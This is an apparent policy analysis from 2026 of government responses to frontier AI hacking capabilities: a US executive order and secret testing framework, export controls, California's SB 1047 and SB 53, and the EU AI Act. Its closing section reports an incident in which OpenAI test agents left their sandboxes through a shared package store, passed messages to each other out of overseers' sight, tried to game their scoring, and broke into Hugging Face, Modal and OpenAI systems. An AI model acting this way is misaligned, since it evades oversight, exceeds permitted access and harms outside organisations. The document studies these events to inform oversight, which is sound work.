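The order took 56 days, and governments rarely move that fast. At AISI's pre-Mythos doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon of the best models would have grown by a factor of only 1.3 in that time. But the order mainly set deadlines for agencies. The framework for new models took 118 days, long enough for the time horizon to grow by a factor of 1.8 at the same rate. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI were each selling a successor system.

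The lag also depends on the starting date. Mythos made the danger much harder to ignore, but Anthropic had already described a largely automated espionage campaign on 13 November 2025. Counted from then, the order took 201 days and the framework 263, which gives growth factors of 2.6 and 3.6.

The export controls were the fastest step. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Amazon warned senior White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards on the same day that Lutnick sent his letter. The department saved time by skipping consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

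### What section 3 of the order provides

Much of Executive Order 14409, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending computer networks. Section 2 directs agencies to protect federal systems, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3 deals with new models. It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following procedure, in consultation with other offices:

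1. The agencies develop and maintain a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. They set a threshold on it, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
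5. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get the model early.

Every step for developers is voluntary. The section ends with the clause Sacks wanted, under which nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer the government one day and still comply with the order. The period ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public release. Section 3 also has no provision for what happens if the agencies decide that a model is dangerous. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), IAPS researcher Theo Bearman asked for the framework to set clear expectations about how companies would act on the findings.

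The NSA makes sense for hacking, because it breaks into foreign networks and protects sensitive American ones. Choosing it moved the work away from CAISI at the Commerce Department. Under section 3, Commerce is only one of the offices the lead agencies consult.

### Dangers outside the threshold

Whether a model qualifies for review depends only on its hacking ability. Bearman wanted the definition to also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research without human help. He warned that the government might otherwise not see those risks before they materialised.

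The omission may matter less in practice than it appears to. Mythos's hacking skill had come from general improvement rather than special training, so a general-purpose model good enough at biology to be worrying will often be good enough at hacking to be covered by the order. Once a model is covered, the order does not confine the agencies to cyber tests. But the three lead agencies are a finance ministry, an electronic intelligence service and a cyber defence agency. None specialises in pathogens, and the order does not name a health agency. A model built specifically for biology could also be dangerous without being able to hack anything. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 already covered more dangers than the government's threshold, because they made the model refuse risky requests in biology and chemistry as well as hacking.

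Internal deployment is a second gap. Joe O'Brien of IAPS pointed out that companies use their best models internally, often long before release, and may never release some of them. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. If the order had been in force and partners had received the model on the day it was announced, the government's 30 days would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after staff started using the model. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, recommended that developers disclose any system at least as capable as their existing best, whatever its stage of development.

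The August framework seems to have done the opposite. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. The framework does limit employees' access to a model during the review and require detailed logs of who uses it. If those rules apply to the developers' own staff, they modestly limit internal deployment, but only for 30 days.

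Loss of control does not appear in the order. Three days after signing it, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security, which calls for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That requirement covers AI that the national security agencies adopt, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, but not models that companies are testing or selling to others.

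The critics are partly right about the American response. Within three months the government had moved beyond Mythos Preview and intervened over three later models, Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. But it was much slower to look for other kinds of danger.

### Whether the benchmark can keep up

The obvious defence of the order is that Section 3 tells the agencies to "maintain" the benchmark, without naming Mythos or fixing a score. They can therefore add harder tests and move the threshold as models improve, without a new law from Congress or a new order from Trump. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, presented the benchmark as a foundation for a mandatory system, and a sturdier one than Biden's order had offered. Brianna Rosen of IAPS likewise thought that the order, despite its focus on cyber security, had begun to build institutions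 that would be needed as AI improved.

This is a good answer to the charge that the government wrote a rule for one model, but it does less to address other dangers, because the benchmark that the agencies must maintain measures hacking. The framework may have partly fixed that. People briefed on it told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one (one whose parameters the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. "National security risks" could include biological weapons. The "state-of-the-art" standard rises automatically as models improve, although it could drop a dangerous model from the list once a better one comes out. The framework does not clearly define either phrase.

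Keeping a benchmark difficult also takes work. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that finished. If models outgrow the NSA's tests as easily, the agency has to start building the next set before models have passed the current one. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the resources for this technical work are unclear.

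Very little is known about how the government has used the benchmark. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more than three weeks before the framework was ready, so that release did not test the finished version. GPT-6 Astra was a better test, because OpenAI had released it by early September and it was the first model to reach the company's own highest threshold for cyber risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that companies were still unsure how to contact the government, who would review their models and which models counted. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The White House had not let companies scan or photograph the framework at the August meeting, so they were working largely from memory.

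The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explained. It reached an agreement with the administration in September, but in early November Cairncross's office declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That month PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre to report to it informally. (The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, evidently a new name for CAISI.)

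Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA designated GPT-6 Astra as covered, how long it examined the model, or whether it has changed the tests since August. The NSA has decent reasons to keep the tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass or fail them, and foreign governments might learn which attacks the agency considers hard. Those reasons do not apply to the procedure, because the government could tell companies whom to call and tell the public which kinds of danger it tests for without revealing any test questions.

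### One model or a trend

The administration gave several reasons for the June controls. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 12 June 2026) that another company claimed to have got past the model's safeguards, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Lutnick's letter cited the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem (*FOX Business' Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

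Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards, was little more than asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The technique had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In a later passage quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same ones. Anthropic conceded that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, nobody could release a frontier model.

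Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but other researchers could check its comparison with rival models by running them on the same code. The strongest argument for the government's response is that the first demonstration of a jailbreak may not show everything the jailbreak can do. A trick that gets a model to find easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and Fable was capable of much more than Opus 4.8. That is a reason to investigate quickly, and perhaps to pause a release for some days. The argument is weaker because the government had apparently examined Fable already. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested the model before release and approved it.

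Many security experts thought the argument about Fable missed the point. "It's not one model; it's the general trend of technology," Schneier told WIRED in *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*. He expected other models to match Mythos and Fable within months, with open-source models taking slightly longer. His essay excerpted in Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026) put open-source models less than a year behind. Tarah Wheeler, a security executive, called it "myopic in the extreme" to think no competitor would catch up. Chris Wysopal, who co-founded the security firm Veracode, asked whether a restriction reduced the risk or mainly slowed down the people trying to make systems safer. On 14 June, a large group of security leaders made this case to the administration in an open letter.

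They were right about rival companies, and if anything too cautious. *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier, 2026) already cited a British group that had found OpenAI's latest public model just as powerful as Mythos. AISI's first results fit that description, since GPT-5.5 matched the original Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, though not the later version. By September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which later solved a much harder range. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival had lasted weeks or months, depending on the test.

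The forecast about open-weight models is harder to score. AISI's work puts them four to six months behind the frontier, so an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would be expected between August and October 2026. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by the Stimson Center, estimated six to nine months, which gives October to January. By August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen were advanced enough to dominate Washington's argument about open models. However, an average gap does not establish that either model can build exploits as well as Mythos Preview, and Kimi K2.7's success with the minor flaws in Amazon's report is weak evidence that they can. Schneier's forecast of less than a year runs until spring 2027, and nothing so far counts against it.

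The August framework leaves these models out. It covers only closed models and specifies that nothing in it restricts open ones after release. Officials told companies that they were considering extending it to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Even then, a voluntary American review would do little about Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The administration was also considering other tools, such as trade blacklisting and liability for American firms that host Chinese models. Those could limit American companies' use of Chinese models, but a criminal who has downloaded the parameters could still run them.

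If rivals were going to catch up anyway, a restriction could at most gain time. A few weeks can help if somebody uses them to patch systems, and even the Stimson Center, which opposed lasting restrictions, allowed that a temporary one may have been right for the first model of its kind. But the June controls took Mythos 5 away from defenders too, while attackers could still use GPT-5.5. Approved organisations waited 14 days to get Mythos 5 back, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had set back allied countries' cyber capabilities. The government has not said what it hardened in the 18 days the controls lasted. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reported that Anthropic strengthened Fable's filters and agreed to work with officials on safety protocols, so the episode somewhat improved the safeguards on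 one model.

### Licensing without a licensing law

By the end of June, several writers had concluded that the United States was licensing frontier models, whatever the order said. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto involuntary regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the limits on GPT-5.6 that the government was setting policy for the whole industry and had not singled out Anthropic. OpenAI complied with those limits but argued in its launch announcement that such government vetting should not become the norm.

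The description fits June and early July well. The government chose which customers could have GPT-5.6 and told OpenAI it could go ahead with the broad launch. Lutnick announced that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When he partly restored Mythos 5, he reserved the right to change the terms and the list of approved users at any time. OpenAI was under no legal order, but it agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what happened to a company that refused one. It is unclear whether the description still fits, because the framework that now governs reviews is unpublished.

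Some critics wanted a different kind of licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears, but called the June action "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" based on no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic similarly supported a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. Fortune (2026) reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought Trump's regime would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's.

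The legal basis was doubtful as well. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the authority plausible and the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called export law a strained fit. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But a model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the export bureau had held that potential access alone does not count. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. The bureau rescinded that rule under Trump in May 2025, and in June 2026 it had to stretch an older power to do a similar job.

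Other critics worried less about the law than about who would hold the power. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagined a president secretly giving his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the opposition. He had no evidence that this had happened, and he accepted that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos. His fear rested on this administration's record. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and was trying to label the company a "supply chain risk". The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against the idea that the June controls were simply revenge, since the government had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI. They don't answer Conner's wider objection that a president could abuse such a power without outsiders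 finding out. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* similarly argued that broad executive discretion was this administration's usual way of governing and that the AI order continued it.

Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October with *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published in the legal journal Lawfare. Conner asked which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see the framework, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AISI depends entirely on companies' willingness to share. OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, so the framework evidently does not rule out all such sharing.

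The June controls had already alarmed other countries. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that the government had undermined its programme for exporting American AI by abruptly cutting foreigners off from the best American models. The Stimson Center expected some countries to turn to Chinese models, which would leave Washington with less influence over the next dangerous model.

The Stimson Center proposed instead spending the money and attention on defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as faster patching and better detection of intruders. Section 2 of the order moves toward this approach, and it would help against an open-weight successor outside the scope of any American review. But the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run the new clearinghouse.

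## Laws written for models that did not yet exist

The Trump administration had to improvise in June 2026 partly because, seventeen months earlier, the president had scrapped a rule designed for models like Mythos. President Biden had issued the rule in October 2023, ordering developers to tell the government about any model trained with more computing power than any publicly known model. California and the European Union later wrote similar laws. American safety rules have often followed a disaster. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The AI rules came before a disaster, which makes them the best evidence against the claim that governments neglect successor systems.

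| Rule | Trigger | Dangers named | How it can change | Internal deployment | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, evading human control | The Commerce Department could revise the trigger | Covered, from the planning of training | Rescinded January 2025 |
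| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and a training cost over $100 million | Weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure, serious crimes by a model acting largely alone | A state agency would have set the trigger from 2027 | Covered | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations; the main duties also need revenue over $500 million | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and other crimes, evading human control | A state department recommends new definitions each year, and the legislature decides | Partly covered, through confidential summaries | In force since January 2026 |
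| EU AI Act (2024) and code of practice (2025) | 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation | The Commission can revise the trigger | Covered by the code, disputed under the Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

### The 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. A company planning to train a model above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its plans to protect the model from theft, and the model's results in safety tests. Until NIST, the standards agency, wrote guidance on those tests, the company had to report any results on biological weapons, self-replication, and finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The last of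 these is almost exactly what made Mythos alarming, and Biden signed the order 29 months before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of that model.

The order also covered internal deployment better than most later rules, because the duty to report began when a developer planned to train a model, whether or not it was ever released. If the order had still been in force, and if training Mythos took more than 10^26 operations (a fairly safe assumption for Anthropic's most capable model), Anthropic would have had to give the government its test results while only its own staff were using the model. Officials might have gained several weeks' notice, but they would have gained no power to act on it, because the order only required reports.

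A president can issue or rescind an executive order quickly. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 and had not finished them when Trump rescinded the order. A more durable system would need Congress to act. Mark and Scher conclude that American courts would expect new legislation before they let an agency approve or refuse AI models, and that even then the normal rulemaking process may be too slow for the technology.

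### Why the rules count operations

All four rules use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model. For most language models the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens in the training data. Running the model on a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to about 10^26.

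This measure appealed to lawmakers because a developer knows the figure before training starts, months before anyone can test what the model can do. It also predicted capability fairly well, since more computation had reliably produced more capable models. Amodei says there is now over a decade of evidence for this pattern. Very few companies could afford 10^26 operations, so the rules would not affect universities and start-ups.

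Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, made total training compute a worse predictor of what a model could do. They learn through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers could add this training to an existing model with a small fraction of the compute used in its original training, and get a large improvement in coding and mathematics. Two models trained with nearly the same total compute could then differ greatly in ability.

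The count also leaves out the computation a model does while someone is using it. Recent models hack better when they can use more tokens, and AISI's larger simulations allow up to 100 million. At two operations per parameter per token, a trillion-parameter model needs 2 × 10^20 operations to use that many, which is two millionths of the American threshold. A user with a bigger budget can therefore make a model much better at hacking without changing the number that determines whether the law applies to it.

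A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice had assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or add criteria based on what models can do. A compute threshold can therefore both include harmless models and miss dangerous ones, but officials can still use it as a simple first filter for deciding which companies to question.

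### California's veto and second attempt

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the four. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", or used it internally for much beyond training and testing. An early version of the California bill also proposed a state division to review developers' yearly certifications, but later amendments removed it.

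Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill because he had doubts about fixed requirements for future models.

Newsom's objection to regulating models by size was reasonable, and reasoning models soon strengthened it. But the bill partly addressed it, because it would have let a state agency set the computing threshold from 2027. The veto left California with no law on catastrophic AI risks for the next fifteen months. The bill's list of critical harms remains relevant. It included attacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage, even if the model only gave a human attacker precise instructions.

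After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a group of experts advised the state on what to do instead, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version. SB 53 was the first state bill on potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

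SB 53 is mainly about disclosure. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks, and to follow it. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not let California test a model or stop a release.

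The legislators had learned from reasoning models, so they counted any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 operations. A developer therefore can't escape the law by counting only the first stage of training. The total still excludes the computation a model uses at run time.

On hacking, California's SB 53 is narrower than the vetoed bill it replaced. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For a cyberattack, the model must also be acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 made several key decisions themselves in each campaign, so their attack might not have qualified however much damage it did. Most people who worried about Mythos in April 2026 feared that human attackers would use it, and the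 vetoed bill described that danger better than the law does.

SB 53 does, however, regulate use inside the company. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews the risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the chance that a model will get around the company's oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These duties are useful, but their deadlines are weak. A company can use a new model for months before its next summary is due, and it decides for itself what "extensively" means.

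The provision for updating the law is weaker still. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether companies could tell in advance that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could check. Both considerations favour definitions based on computing power over those based on tests of ability, since nobody can test a model before it exists. The department can only advise, so any change needs another act of the legislature. Its yearly review also doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the narrow wording on cyberattacks.

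### Europe's compulsory forecast

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

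A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that its safety chapter went well beyond what companies were then doing. The chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, also contains something that none of the American rules have, which is a duty to forecast:

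1. For each danger the code names, the developer defines a series of risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and the developer's model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. The developer describes in general terms the safeguards and security it would need at each tier.
3. It estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain its assumptions.
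4. It gives the whole document, unredacted, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

METR (2025) published a template that companies can adapt, with a section for these estimates. The code also requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and consider how it expects to build and use models over the next 12 months. When it reports on a model, it must describe how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ in what they can do. It must also update the report if the model's abilities change materially because of more training, new tools or more computation at run time, which covers much of what a compute threshold misses.

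AISI's figures for hacking give some idea of how useful the forecasts are likely to be. Suppose that in November 2025 a developer had set its next cyber tier at tasks that take an expert eight hours. That is 30 times the 16-minute horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, or 4.9 doublings. A model would have reached the tier at the end of 2028 at the doubling time AISI estimated in November, or in August 2027 at the one it estimated in February. Mythos reached it by the middle of 2026. A developer knows more than AISI about its own next model and could have made a better forecast, but anyone who simply projected the trend would have predicted a date at least a year too late.

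Even a poor forecast is useful if it makes a company write down what it would do at the next tier and an official then asks questions about it. The main weakness is that each company chooses its own tiers. A company that sets its next tier very high can truthfully report that that tier is years away. The code requires companies to justify their choices but sets no common scale, so the AI Office can't easily compare their forecasts.

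It is also unclear who in Brussels has time to read them. In their statement, the drafters praised the AI Office's staff but said they were so busy with urgent deadlines that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They asked for a foresight unit and backed a call for 100 people in the office's safety unit. A year later, the unit that would use the new enforcement powers had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain has the experts that the EU is short of, but it lacks the law.

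It is disputed whether the European rules cover internal deployment. Companies that signed the code promised to proceed with developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable, and the code's glossary includes a developer's own use in its definition of use. But the code is a way of complying with the Act, which was written for finished products with a launch date. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang Ying (2026), writing for the Internet Law Review, sees this as a structural gap, because a model can be at its most dangerous while the company is still testing it.

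### What the laws did in April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos, Biden's order had been revoked, SB 1047 had never become law, and SB 53 had been in effect for three months. The AI Act's duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another four months.

California's law, SB 53, probably applied from the day of the announcement. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, and Project Glasswing's partners were using Mythos. Anthropic therefore had to publish a summary of its risk assessments. The law accepts a system card for this purpose, and Anthropic published one that day. The big developers had been publishing system cards for years, so the public would probably have learned most of this without the law. But Anthropic could no longer choose to say nothing, and a materially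 false statement about catastrophic risk could now cost it money.

Officials might have learned more from the confidential summaries. If the quarters were counted from 1 January, the first summary would have been due around the end of March, five weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos and about a week before the announcement, so the Office of Emergency Services may have known about the model before the public did. Outsiders can't check, because California's public records law doesn't cover the summaries and Anthropic was free to choose another schedule. In any case, the office is better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires, and SB 53 gives it no power to act on a model that worries it.

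Anthropic's discovery also did not count as a critical safety incident. SB 53's definition requires that someone has already been harmed, except when a model deceives its developer. A company that finds its new model can break into every major operating system therefore does not have to report that finding as a critical safety incident.

Anthropic had signed the European code, so it had to give the AI Office its framework and its forecasts. The code also requires every signatory to set risk tiers for large-scale cyberattacks. But Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale, so it could argue that the model was not yet on the European market and that the main duties had not begun. That argument would have been much harder to make about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June.

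The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, 117 days after the announcement. It can demand documents, access and evaluate models, order a company to fix a problem, and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in Europe, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, 300 times what California can seek for one violation.

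The EU had put off other parts of the Act, moving its rules for certain high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028 (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)). It kept to the timetable for frontier models, but developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The extra time does little for the leading companies, since no one worries much about their 2025 models any more.

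The AI Office used its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to Zhang, and asked about cyber security, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By October the office had also written to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied to those incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

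After the Mythos announcement, the EU's AI Act, written years in advance, became enforceable just one day before the White House finished the framework it had started in June. European lawmakers lost their head start by giving companies two years to prepare. But the AI Act is public and binding, while the American framework is voluntary and secret. The American order also measures only hacking, whereas the European code already listed biological weapons and loss of control.

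### General rules and specific ones

SB 53 needed no amendment after Mythos. Legislators had written hacking, biological attacks and loss of control into its opening findings in 2025, and its requirement that companies manage catastrophic risks will still make sense for whatever they build in 2028. But a requirement that broad gave Anthropic no guidance in April on whether to release the model. A company that sold Mythos to any paying customer could also have complied with SB 53, as long as it published its assessment and followed its own framework.

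The specific parts of these laws go out of date fastest. The 10^25 threshold was causing trouble a year after the Act came into force, and SB 1047's limit of $100 million would have meant something different each year as training costs changed. But the specific parts are also the ones officials can enforce without an argument. Anyone with the figures can check whether a company used 10^26 operations, whereas two honest experts could disagree over whether a risk is "acceptable".

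The European code tries to avoid this problem by having companies supply the specifics and revise them every year. This is sensible because the companies know the most about their next models, but they also have a reason to set themselves easy limits. One remedy is an outside check. According to Zhang, a newer Illinois law can be triggered by development as well as release, and adds yearly third-party audits. Anthropic backed that law, as it had backed SB 53.

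In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". If the NCSC is right about open-weight models, that time will come in 2027.

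## The Hugging Face incident: AI agents that attacked targets no one had set

After Mythos, governments mostly prepared for people who would use a released model to break into computers. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, AI models broke into an outside company without anyone asking them to. Most of them were copies of a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Their main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

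### What the agents were asked to do

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each agent (a copy of a model working on one task) got software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves an attack worked. Each agent's instructions included a warning that any other method would count as a failure. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no general internet access and no contact with the other agents.

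ExploitGym's developers estimate that the intended flaw can't be exploited in 30 to 40% of the exercises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

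The sandboxes shared one service, an internal store of software packages. Stuck agents discovered they could leave messages there for other agents and use the store to reach the internet. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They split up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

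Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to check how each agent got its flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made answers. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the program never made that check.

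On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed. Another agent had already taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and the application became a base for later attacks. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to the unreleased research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How people found out

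| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note in the package store asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | One reached the internet through the store | In late May an OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Their traffic crashed the store | OpenAI's security staff opened an incident, then rebuilt the store |
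| 8 July | They set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests |
| 10–12 July | They broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | |
| 13 July | They made their last significant attack on Hugging Face and turned to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19 July | They took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
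| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two events, told Hugging Face and went public |

Hugging Face had therefore stopped the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report to the same effect. OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to intervene. Another team had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant the board was. They repaired the store and let the tests resume.

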